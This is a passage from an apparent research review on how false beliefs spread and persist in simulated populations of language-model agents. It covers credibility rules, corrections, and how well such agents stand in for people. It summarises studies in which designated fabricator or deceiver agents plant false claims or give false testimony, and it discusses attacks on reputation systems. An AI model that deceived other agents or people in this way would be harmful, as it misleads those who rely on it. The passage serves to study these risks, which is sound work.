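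This makes the rule like a market in which traders profit from buying before a price rises. *Credibility Governance* describes the social signal as a stand-in for public evidence, but an agent can gain credibility by guessing where the crowd will go next, without looking at evidence. An agent can gain even when nobody moves. In round 2 of the worked example, backers of the false topic regain credibility while backers of the true one lose it, so an agent who switched to the false topic then would gain credibility. The switching penalty may be there to prevent this.

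Rewarding people for agreeing with later opinions can work in principle. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) designs a market for questions whose answers will never be known. It compares each forecast with that of a later participant who has seen enough additional forecasts. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The market also has equilibria in which everyone makes the same forecast whatever they believe, though the paper describes these as less plausible. Credibility Governance has no comparable proof. This may not matter much in POLIS, because the agents were asked about the topics rather than told to maximise their credibility, but people on a real platform would soon learn what the rule rewards.

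In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated agents that learn by trial and error which of two options gives the higher reward, and that are influenced more by confident neighbours. Agents are more confident when they decide quickly on strong evidence, but they can still be wrong. Moderate social influence sped up correction. Strong influence sometimes left the group stuck on the worse option, because confident early mistakes spread before anyone had learned enough to correct them. The group was also more likely to settle on the worse option when agents paid more attention to confident neighbours.

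Credibility Governance multiplies confidence by a factor that grows exponentially with credibility, so it could have a similar tipping point. He et al.'s sensitivity analysis varied the number of agents, the starting split and the gap in natural speed, but not how strongly credibility affects influence. Populations converged faster and more smoothly when they were larger or started with more believers in the truth.

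### Advantages given to the truth

In POLIS, the truth has a higher natural speed, a higher ceiling and ten agents who rarely abandon it. The speed and the ceiling are defensible, because a simulation needs some evidence favoring the truth. With a smaller gap in natural speed, convergence was slower and more erratic, and the group could end with less support for the truth. He and colleagues didn't report a run with no gap, which would show how much the rule contributes when the evidence doesn't favor the truth.

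The ten steadfast agents may matter more. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, summarise how large a committed minority must be to overturn a group's convention, such as which of two words to use. The threshold was 25% in experiments with people, 10% to 40% in theoretical models and 2% to 67% in populations of language-model agents, depending on the model. A committed 10% could therefore be enough to convert some simulated populations without any reputation rule. These figures come from choices between equally good conventions. Agents choosing between a true and a false topic may behave differently, but a minority favoured by the evidence should need fewer committed members.

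The models may also have their own biases. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that groups of agents running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct switched from one convention to another without any committed agents pushing them. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small language models changed their beliefs after reading a peer's view, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the same patterns. Each model's bias and the wording of the messages determined the group's final beliefs, and populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

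If the model behind the POLIS agents were biased towards the topic labelled true, the whole group would drift towards it, and a rule that rewards movement would speed up the drift. The results would look as if the rule had led the group to the truth. A simple check would be to swap the two topics, so that the agents read the same descriptions but the evidence and the ten steadfast agents favour the other one. If the rule helps groups follow the evidence, the results should be about the same after the swap. Another check would be to put the ten steadfast agents on the false side. All four systems used the same agents, so a bias or a committed minority can't by itself explain why Credibility Governance beat the others. But either could determine whether the rule boosts the truth or the falsehood.

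### Attackers and real data

He and colleagues also added attackers who tried to fake surges of support. Credibility Governance lost less accuracy than staking or upvotes under several kinds of attack, and it tolerated a larger share of attackers before it failed. When the researchers varied noise and the share of attackers together, Credibility Governance kept working in conditions where staking failed more than half the time. They present these results, like those for the shock, as charts.

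The researchers describe two attacks that they didn't test. An attacker could build up credibility honestly and then exploit it at a critical moment. Or a group could pay people outside the platform to change sides together, which would look like a genuine shift of opinion. The worked example suggests that the first attack would gain little at the published settings, because an attacker could build up so little credibility. But if a platform gave credibility more weight so that reliable people had real influence, the attack would also become more rewarding. The second attack is more worrying because the rule rewards coordinated surges of support. The researchers suggest limiting how quickly credibility can rise, auditing agents with a lot of influence, and requiring several independent signals to agree before influence shifts.

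The researchers also acknowledge that the rule could slow correction if the public signal stays biased for a long time, because it would then give influence to the wrong people. A strong, coordinated start by one side can also dominate the signal. Bias often lasts a long time after real shocks, as with the claims of election fraud that Trump repeated for years, so the rule may not work in many of the cases where a group most needs help.

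The rule has so far been tested only on simulated agents. He and colleagues propose replaying it on records from forecasting tournaments, scientific peer review and online forums. Forecasting tournaments would be the most informative because their questions eventually have known answers. Researchers could weight forecasters by this rule and, separately, by past accuracy, then compare how quickly each combined forecast recovered after a false report. They could also check whether the rule gave credibility to accurate forecasters or just to those who changed their forecasts before the crowd did.

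## Recovery in simulated populations of language-model agents

In POLIS, agents moved slowly towards the truth even without a reputation rule, while receiving a new reading of the evidence every round. Other studies have simulated groups with no reputation rule and no new evidence. Two of these studies silenced the source of a false claim partway through, and in both most of the damage remained.

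### Removing the source

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built groups of six agents that exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. One agent, the fabricator, promotes a false claim. The other five are "honest", meaning only that nobody tells them what to conclude. The 540 claims range from ordinary to impossible, and all concern things that don't exist, such as a wristband that the electronics company Xiaomi never made.

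The fabricator starts by posting a message and publishing an article. Ten rounds follow. In each one, an honest agent:

1. searches the web for the claim and sees the top three results;
2. reads these along with its neighbours' latest messages and its own notes, and then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain;
3. rewrites its notes in up to 300 words;
4. publishes an article supporting the claim if it has accepted it.

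The researchers tested ten models. When they simply asked a model about the claims, it accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of honest agents accepted a claim, depending on the model and who could message whom. Averaged over three network layouts, this share was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

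Yu and colleagues tested whether belief would recover by silencing the fabricator after round 4 and letting the honest agents continue. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of honest agents that accepted the claim.

| Model and time | Ordinary claims | Unusual claims | Far-fetched claims | Impossible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, round 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
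| Qwen3-8B, round 10, fabricator silent | 95.5 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, round 10, fabricator still active | 95.7 | 95.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, round 5 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, round 10, fabricator silent | 73.3 | 73.4 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, round 10, fabricator still active | 74.0 | 73.5 | 52.4 | 57.9 |

Acceptance changed by at most 0.8 points after the fabricator fell silent, and sometimes it rose. A fabricator that stayed active gained at most 2.6 points more. Five rounds is a short time, but the table shows no sign of recovery, so the half-life can't be estimated.

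The agents had no way to discover that many of these claims were false. The simulated web began with 1,618 background pages, none of which mentioned the invented things. An agent that reads that Xiaomi released a certain wristband in 2022 can find nothing that contradicts it, and the claim is plausible because companies often release new wristbands. The impossible claims are a harder test, because they break a definition, an institutional rule or a law of physics that the model may already know. More than half of the agents still accepted them, even after the fabricator had gone.

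### How stored text keeps a claim alive

In one trial, an agent running on GPT-5.5 came to accept the claim about the wristband over two rounds. In round 1, it searched the web and found the fabricator's article and two real pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It answered "uncertain" because only one source mentioned the product. In round 2, a neighbour told it that the claim was true, and all three of its search results were about the wristband. The fabricator had written one, and two agents that had already accepted the claim had written the others. The agent then accepted the claim and published an article of its own.

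The agent was right to want a second source, but the new articles all traced back to the fabricator. A reader makes the same mistake by treating ten posts that call the water "unsafe" as ten independent tastings. The mistake gets easier to make as articles accumulate. If all five honest agents accept a claim from the beginning, the web holds 30 articles supporting it by the end of round 5, only five of them by the fabricator. It then gains five more each round, even though the fabricator has stopped publishing.

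Yu and colleagues suggest that both the stored articles and the agents' notes may keep the belief going. They tested how much each channel matters by switching channels off, using Qwen3-8B and a fabricator that stayed active:

| What agents could use | Share accepting the claim (%) |
|---|---|
| Messages, notes and web search | 84.4 |
| Web search only | 85.0 |
| Web search and messages | 88.2 |
| Web search and notes | 86.0 |
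| Messages and notes | 29.8 |
| Messages only | 27.5 |
| Notes only | 6.6 |

Web search spreads the claim most effectively. In a related test, agents read ten search results without any discussion, and 88.1% of the agents accepted the claim when only one of the ten articles was false.

The figure for notes is less informative than it seems, because agents that had only their notes never saw the fabricator's messages or articles and so had nothing false to remember. Notes could still matter if someone deleted the articles, since an agent's record of having accepted the claim would survive, but the researchers didn't test this.

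Republishing by honest agents made little difference. Acceptance was 83.1% when they never published anything and 84.4% when they published after accepting, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to keep acceptance high. But the fabricator was active throughout this test as well. Honest agents' copies would matter more if a platform removed everything the fabricator had written, because up to 25 of those copies from the first five rounds would remain.

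The belief also affected what the agents recommended. Yu and colleagues asked them for three products, performers or other items from the category in the claim. Between 13.1% and 75.8% of the answers included the nonexistent item, depending on the model and whether it searched again.

### Articles that repeat a claim without endorsing it

An article can pass on a false claim without supporting it. For example, a local website might write, "Some residents say a factory leak reached the water supply, but the council disputes this." The article doesn't take a side, but a writer who uses it as a source still gets the whole rumour.

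In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write news articles about 12 facts. In each of five rounds, two writers per model received a set of source texts, six with a false version of the fact and two with the correct one, and combined them into a short article. From round 3, some writers also received the two articles from the previous round. For comparison, other writers received original source texts instead of those articles, three quarters of them false.

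By the last round, the writers who received earlier articles were 7.29 percentage points more likely to include the complete false claim, but 8.33 points less likely to endorse it. Each group had 96 articles (12 facts, four models and two writers), so these are net differences of seven and eight articles, and they varied across facts and models. The effect is small, but it fits a pattern in which later writers add "reportedly" and keep the false detail.

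Liu then replaced the false details in the earlier articles with vaguer wording. If those details had sustained the error, later writers should have repeated it less often. For the 12 main facts, they repeated it about as often as before, probably because every assignment came with six new false texts. Since the false texts never stopped arriving, the experiment can't show whether earlier articles alone would sustain an error.

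### A deceiver in a group that has the facts

Yu and colleagues' agents had little evidence against the claims, whereas each group in *When Truth Is Distributed* had all the facts it needed, split among five agents. The researchers wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object around, and gave each agent part of the story. In one, Amelia puts a turnip in a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it to a green pantry. The agents have to work out where it ended up, but only Hannah and Lucas saw the last move.

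Each agent privately votes on the answer at five points: before hearing from the others, after everyone has given testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. In the deceptive version, one of the two agents who saw the last move gives a false account of it. For example, Hannah claims that the turnip later went back into the bottle. The researchers ran both versions of every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which makes 360 runs of each. They counted a majority when at least three of the other four agents agreed.

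With honest testimony, 72.5% of the groups ended with a majority for the truth, compared with 14.2% when there was one deceiver. About half of the groups that failed under deception settled on the deceiver's answer, and the rest reached no majority for any location.

Most of the damage came before the discussion began. The gap between honest and deceived groups was already 49 points after the testimony and grew by only nine during the discussion. In deceived groups, three rounds of discussion raised the share of groups with a majority for the truth by about two points, and the share with a majority for the deceiver's answer by 16. Although the honest witness's testimony was available the whole time, the three agents who hadn't seen the last move endorsed the deceiver's version in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%.

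Some of this may have been reasonable. The deceiver presented an old location as the most recent one, so its account was often compatible with the honest witness's report of an earlier move. An agent that didn't suspect a lie would naturally follow the account presented as later. The researchers also set the models to reason only briefly or not at all, and with more careful reasoning they might have caught some of the contradictions.

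To find out what effect a deceiver has after it leaves, the researchers reran the stories with GPT-5.5 and made the key agent leave before the discussion. When it left without giving any testimony, 93 of the 120 groups still reached a majority for the truth, so most groups had enough evidence without it. When it left after giving false testimony, only 37 did, which was close to the result when the deceiver stayed and argued.

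In the last round, after the deceiver had left, 273 honest agents still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted it. The share of referring agents who accepted it stayed at 70% to 72% throughout. When the deceiver stayed, more agents referred to the testimony, but this hardly changed the final result.

### Discussion compared with a simple vote

False claims also spread when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents discuss a question about common sense, general knowledge or ethics for up to five turns. Some of the agents were first given a misleading passage as background.

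A discussion among three agents might beat one misled agent simply because the other two outvote it. To separate this from the effect of talking, the researchers compared each discussion with a vote by three agents that never communicated, with the same number of them misled.

When one of the three agents had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The two agents without the passage would usually have won the vote, but in discussion the misled agent sometimes persuaded one of them.

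When two or all three agents were misled, discussion was up to 24 points more accurate than the silent vote, and up to 29 points if the group settled its answer by consensus. Discussion improved accuracy on every task for two of the three models. With the third, Llama-3.3, it beat the vote on ethics questions, and on general knowledge when all three agents were misled, but did worse on common sense. Since discussion could help even when every agent had read the falsehood, the correction must sometimes have come from information already in the model.

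When two agents disagreed, a misled agent was no more likely to change the other's mind than an agent that hadn't read the passage. But misled agents disagreed with their peers far more often (50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39%), so they had more chances to change someone's mind.

On the common-sense questions, correct information spread more easily than false information. One correctly informed agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the gain from three such agents, while one misled agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from three. In the stories about moved objects, by contrast, agents preferred the false testimony. The most likely reason is that a model can check a common-sense answer against its own knowledge, but has no knowledge of where an object in an invented story was moved.

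### Corrections before and after a claim spreads

Yu and colleagues compared two precautions applied from the start with two corrections introduced after round 5, when the fabricator had already stopped. All these tests used Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Agents accepting the claim (%) | Claims that all five agents accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7 | 76.3 |
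| "Official source" label on the genuine background pages | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Article refuting the claim | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8 | 10.9 |

The model accepted 4.1% of the claims when asked without any discussion. If this is the baseline, the fabricator caused a shift of about 80 percentage points. Five rounds after the correction sent to everyone, roughly 30% of that shift remained, so the half-life was under five rounds. After the refuting article, about two thirds remained.

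Part of the difference comes from reach. Every agent received the direct correction, while the refuting article had to compete for one of three search results against as many as 30 articles that supported the claim. A fact-check that few Trump supporters opened had the same problem. The corrections also differed in strength. In the direct one, agents read that a review had found the claim false, while the researchers had the refuting articles argue only that the evidence in a supporting post didn't prove it. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap would remain if both had used the same words.

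The official labels' lack of effect is easier to explain, because the labelled pages never mentioned the invented thing. Even an agent that trusted those pages completely had no reason to reject the claim. The reminder asked agents to form their own judgement and assess their sources, which is hard when the sources all agree.

A warning worked much better in Becker and colleagues' experiments. One sentence telling agents that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when groups voted and 28 when they decided by consensus. With voting, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. These agents often knew enough to answer without the passage, so they could use their own knowledge once they doubted the passage.

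*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* suggests a stronger form of prevention. Its simulations show that giving an agent a simple prior belief can make it anything from receptive to other agents' claims to completely immune to them. Such a prior could protect a group from a false claim, but a completely immune agent would also ignore a correction. The agents' character may matter too. Nasim and Fay report that Lin and colleagues studied how open-mindedness and ideology affect a community's response to misinformation shocks and corrections.

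In the same simulations, beliefs were harder to remove than to prevent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that corrections after the fact did far better than precautions, because their corrections named the claim and their precautions were general advice. A fair comparison would use an advance warning about the specific claim, which they didn't test.

### Does belief recover once the source stops?

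| Study | Does the source stop? | What could lead agents back to the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | yes, after round 4 | only what the model already knows | acceptance changed by 0.8 points or less in five rounds |
| *When Truth Is Distributed* | yes, before the discussion | the other agents' evidence, which is enough | a majority for the truth in 37 of 120 groups, compared with 93 without false testimony |
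| Becker and colleagues | no, the misled agents keep the passage | what the model already knows | discussion beat a silent vote mainly when most agents were misled |
| Liu | no, false texts keep arriving | a quarter of the incoming texts | the false claim appeared slightly more often, with less endorsement |

Only two of the studies test unaided recovery, and neither found much of it. In the first, silencing the source did not end the exposure. The fabricator's articles stayed at the top of the search results and honest agents kept adding to them, so the shock was still going on in round 10. The study shows that a false claim can persist after its source is silenced if the text stays online. It does not show that belief persists after people stop encountering the claim.

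The stories about moved objects come closer to the second situation, because the deceiver spoke once and left. But the other agents could still see its testimony, and they quoted it to one another for three more rounds. People might forget a false claim they heard once, but these agents could not, because the claim stayed word for word in the text they read before every answer.

Neither study supplied new evidence after the source had gone. Their groups behaved much like those in the averaging model, whereas POLIS agents, who did get new evidence, slowly recovered. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether new evidence made the difference. Researchers could investigate by silencing the fabricator in every group, then deleting its articles in some groups and adding a little true evidence each round in others, and running them all for several times as long.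 That would show whether these beliefs last because the false text remains, because no true evidence arrives, or because the agents keep a conclusion once they have reached it.

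## What simulations can and cannot say about real information ecosystems

Whether a simulated population recovers can depend on how researchers build its members. Nasim and Fay replayed the same campaigns on two simulated populations. In one, language-model agents wrote and revised their opinions in words. In the other, each opinion was a number that a formula updated every round. Eight rounds after the campaigns ended, their effect had almost disappeared from the numerical population but mostly persisted among the language-model agents.

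### The same campaigns in two populations

One campaign agent argued for the contested claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, and another argued against it. Each could deliver up to 250 messages to a population of 30 over 25 rounds, and eight rounds without messages followed. Nasim and Fay then replayed every delivery to the matching numerical agent in the same round, counting each one as a push of fixed size.

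After the quiet rounds, the language-model agents were still 0.03 to 0.15 closer to accepting the claim, on a scale from −1 to +1, than in matched runs without campaigns. In the numerical population, the largest remaining difference was 0.016.

The formula produces the second result because its anchor of strength 0.3 leaves only about 0.7⁸, or 6%, of an effect after eight quiet rounds. The language-model agents had the same anchor weight, but a model rewriting an opinion in words doesn't have to follow a weight as a formula does. Recovery was therefore built into one population, while its absence from the other came from language-model behavior that nobody chose or measured. Neither result shows how quickly people would return to their old views.

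### Drift, convergence and campaigners who changed sides

The matched runs without campaigns also showed how much the language-model agents change when left alone. All eight topics began with the same mix of attitudes, yet the populations drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. Their opinions also converged, with variance falling by 29% to 45% whatever the claim. In networks of two opposed communities, the variance between the communities fell by roughly a third to a half without any campaign. By contrast, Trump and Biden supporters moved further apart on election fraud after 2020. If a shock divides a simulated group, the division may therefore shrink simply because the agents tend to converge.

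The campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, often didn't argue for the side they were assigned. On the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97% of the promoter's messages argued that the claim was false, typically beginning "I will not argue that MMR causes autism". On the claim that 5G networks harm health, the promoter asserted the claim in only 7% of its messages and hedged in 55%. On the claim that vaccination has reduced childhood deaths, the agent assigned to deny it supported it in 58% of its messages, and its campaign raised acceptance of the claim by 0.21. Looking only at the assigned roles would lead to the mistaken conclusion that attacks on vaccines backfire.

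Nasim and Fay describe their results inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the quiet rounds did not bring the effect back towards zero for any of the eight claims. In the appendix, they write that for two false claims, one about 5G and one about the dangers of genetically modified food, the campaign for the claim produced a small gain that vanished in the quiet rounds, while the campaign against it had a lasting effect. The final measurements fit the appendix better, since no campaign left acceptance of a false claim above its level in the matched runs.

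If the appendix is right, these populations did recover from misinformation. But only the campaign about genetically modified food was much of a test, because the promoter hardly promoted the other two false claims.

### How a language model can fake a recovery

The drift towards well-supported claims probably comes from what the model learned in training. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured this pull in six models by having pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds. Each agent started with an assigned opinion from −2 to +2. In most models, the two agents moved towards a shared position, usually in the first round. That position was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion. On topics with a scientific consensus, such as vaccination, it was near the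 consensus.

This pull can look exactly like recovery from a shock. In simplified form, the agent's opinion x moves each round by

change in x = β × (b − x),

where b is the model's default position and β is the strength of the pull. Suppose the default is full acceptance of the truth (b = 1), the pull is 0.5, and a shock lowers average acceptance from 0.2 to −0.6. Nobody receives any evidence afterwards.

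| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without the shock | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Group with the shock | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gap halves each round, although the agents have learned nothing. The usual way to remove drift is to compare against a matched run without the shock, but that doesn't help here because the pull toward the default is stronger on the group further from it. Brockers and colleagues found that this pull weakens after a few rounds in most models, so a simulated group could also stop short of the truth and appear to have a residual belief.

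Invented claims create the opposite problem. A model has no default position on the nonexistent wristband in the study by Yu and colleagues, so its agents had none to return to. People usually fall between these extremes, since they know something about a topic but not the answer.

A better check is to change the model's default. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each of five positions. The defaults moved in the direction of the training, and the version trained on the most dismissive messages was drawn towards rejecting the importance of climate change. Researchers could repeat a shock experiment with a model trained to favour the false claim. If the group still recovered, more of the recovery could be attributed to the evidence or the rule under test.

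### Simulated people compared with real ones

The pairs in that experiment had no human counterparts, but other researchers have compared simulated people with the real people they represented. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six language models played each participant, using a profile of that person's age, education, personality and other traits.

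When the profile included the person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction in their final answers. They still missed individual answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. When the models had to guess the starting view from the rest of the profile, the final answers of all six differed systematically from the participants'. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

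In a simulation that runs for many rounds, each round starts from the opinions that the previous one produced. Even if researchers begin with real survey answers, the simulated opinions may soon stop resembling human ones, which leaves the models without their most important information. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift.

The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A test of one round of belief change can miss this difference. Suppose a false report convinces 100 people, of whom 20 give it up at once and 80 never do, while in a simulation each believer has a 20% chance of giving it up in every round. Both groups have about 80 believers after one round, but after ten rounds the real group still has 80 and the simulated one has about 11. A model can therefore match people over one round and still be badly wrong about how much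 false belief remains.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found that simulated people are also more conformist than real ones. In the original experiment, participants rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated them, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had 12 models play 341 of these participants. Among the real participants, the correlation between distance from the others' average and movement towards it was about 0.32. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 in one, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. After a misinformation shock, simulated groups could therefore recover faster than real ones if most members still accepted the truth, or get stuck more easily if most had come to believe the falsehood.

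Two thirds of the statements were false. Initial belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged about 2.25 for people and 1.45 for models that reason before answering. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at recognising false statements. If so, agents built on them already doubt some of the misinformation before the simulated correction begins.

Groups of simulated people also agree too readily. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded discussions in 697 groups of four Americans, covering 107 topics in all. Each person talked to the other three in turn and privately reported an opinion before and after, on a six-point scale. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. One participant distrusted mainstream news throughout, but the agent playing that person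 said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Chuang and colleagues then trained the model further on some of the human discussions. In groups it had not seen, the spread fell by 0.06, which was much closer to the human figure. The training also helped on new topics and with two other small models, but it did not remove the differences in how individuals changed their opinions.

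Simulations are also weak on belief and sharing. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had language models answer three surveys on false claims in place of the original participants. The table shows the correlation between belief in a claim and willingness to share it, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Survey | Participants | Correlation among people | Correlation among simulated people |
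|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 486 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 377 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Politics in the pandemic, South Korea | 708 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In such a simulation, a fall in sharing would almost always mean a fall in belief, which isn't true of people. The simulated answers were also too predictable from the profiles, which explained 58% to 87% of their variation but only 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers. Information about a person's friends and discussion partners helped to predict the human answers but made almost no difference to the simulated ones. The models might therefore underestimate the effect of corrections that work because they come from a friend.

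Better models may narrow some of these gaps. Many of the models tested were small, and Pohl and colleagues found that larger models in the same family usually made smaller errors. But newer models weren't consistently better, and a model that knows more facts may be a worse stand-in for someone who is misinformed.

### The case for simulating people

Simulations allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. For example, researchers can expose similar groups to shocks of several sizes to find how large a shock must be before belief stops recovering. They can also repeat a simulation many times, and Nasim and Fay's study had 992 runs.

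Simulated people also match real ones in some respects. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite two examples in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. In a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 people from interview transcripts, and these predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already useful for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

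These successes are compatible with the failures because a model can get the average response right while getting individual responses wrong, and can predict which message will work best without predicting how well it will work. Pohl and colleagues cite replications by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced the main results of psychology and management experiments, but with consistently larger effects than in people. Predicting the response to one message is also easier than predicting a recovery, because errors in each round carry over into the next.

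*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half explicitly checked whether their agents varied as much as people do, and most of those that checked found too little variation. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little limit their claims to broad patterns in group behaviour.

### Which claims a simulation can support

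How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on the claim that researchers want to make from it.

| Claim | What has to be realistic | Support from current simulations |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | the steps of the mechanism | good |
| One rule works better than another under stated assumptions | whatever affects the two rules differently | moderate, if the ranking holds in several models |
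| A rule breaks in certain conditions | the behaviour that breaks it | useful as a warning, weak as reassurance |
| Recovery takes a certain number of days | the size and timing of every influence | none so far |

The easiest thing for a simulation to show is that a mechanism is possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which simple rules about where people prefer to live produce segregated neighbourhoods. The model doesn't reproduce any real city, but it shows that segregation can arise in this way. Yu and colleagues similarly showed that articles left online can keep a false claim alive after its author has gone silent, though their result doesn't show how often this happens among people.

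When a simulation compares two rules, both face the same agents, so some of the agents' faults affect both equally. But Nasim and Fay's replay shows that the ranking can still depend on the type of agent. In the numerical population, each side did best to save its messages for the last third of the campaign. That rule failed among the language-model agents. There, the side promoting the claim did better when the two sides campaigned at different times, while its opponent generally did better when they campaigned at the same time, so no pair of schedules was stable.

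The choice of language model can affect a simulation's results. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran 214 simulated social networks whose agents used different models. In networks that mixed four models, an agent's model explained 32% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, while the agent's assigned personality explained 6%. Posts by one model, gpt-oss-20b, received about 1.4 times their proportional share of comments. In a simulation that ranks posts by popularity, a correction could therefore spread widely just because of which model wrote it.

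In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse the biases of individual models, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. A result from 30 agents may therefore not hold for 3,000. Before recommending a rule, researchers should check that it outperforms the alternatives with several models and group sizes, and preferably in a numerical population too.

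One of the better uses of a simulation is finding the point where a rule breaks. The simulations by He and colleagues, for example, found one for the staking system. A failure like this may come from a quirk of the agents, such as excessive conformity, but a platform should still investigate it before adopting the rule. A rule's success in a simulation is weaker evidence than its failure, particularly when the rule is meant to withstand deliberate attacks. Human attackers are willing to argue that vaccines cause autism, but if the simulated ones refuse to, almost any defence will seem to work.

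### Why rounds can't be turned into days

Researchers could try to convert rounds into days by calibrating against human data. The numerical agents' anchor gives a half-life of 1.9 rounds, and the effects of fact-checks in the 2020 election experiments had a half-life of about 12 days. If these represent the same process, a round lasts about six days. Nasim and Fay's 25-round campaign would then last five months, and agents would read one another's opinions about once every six days. For the language-model agents, no round length would work, because the effect hardly faded.

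Even a good calibration of simulated rounds to real time would fit only one process. People forget a correction over days whether or not they talk to anyone, they influence one another when they meet, and public evidence arrives on its own schedule, such as when a laboratory publishes its tests. A simulation typically advances all three together. If residents discuss the water every day at first and once a month later, a round of conversation covers a day at first and a month later, while forgetting continues at its own pace. The time to recover then depends on the order of events as well as the number of rounds.

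Many language-model agents don't forget between rounds, because they reread the same text no matter how much time a round represents. Researchers would have to add forgetting, and the rate they chose would largely determine the recovery time that the simulation was meant to predict.

### A test against human recovery

A convincing validation would require a simulation to predict a human recovery curve that its designers had not seen. It could work as follows:

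1. Researchers randomly assign people to read a fact-check of a circulating false claim or an unrelated article, for perhaps 20 claims. Following corrections avoids the ethical problem of leaving people misinformed.
2. They measure belief immediately and again after one, two, four and eight weeks, questioning different people each time so that repeated questions don't affect the answers.
3. The simulation's designers receive everyone's starting beliefs and the full results for ten of the claims, which they use to set the length of a round and the speed of forgetting.
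4. They publish their predictions for the other ten claims before anyone collects the follow-up data.
5. The researchers compare these predictions with the results and with the predictions of much simpler methods.

The order of the last steps matters because a language model's training data may already describe past events. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulation that appears to predict a past event may be drawing on that data, and that removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably prevent this.

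A simulation adds nothing to a forecast of recovery time unless it beats a simple curve whose only adjustable number is a constant half-life. If a fact-check lowers false belief by 10.5 points and the half-life is 12 days, 7 points remain after one week, 2.1 after four weeks and 0.4 after eight. A simulation in which effects never fade would predict 10.5 points throughout, so even a modest experiment could rule it out. It is much harder to show that a simulation beats the curve. Detecting an effect of 2.1 points would take about 3,200 people in each group, if answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30.

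Besides the average, the simulation should predict how many people return fully to their old belief and how many keep the correction, since simulated groups tend to vary too little. Repeating the test with groups of people who talk to one another would show whether the simulation gets social influence right, and using claims with stronger and weaker corrections would show whether it works beyond the effect sizes used to tune it.

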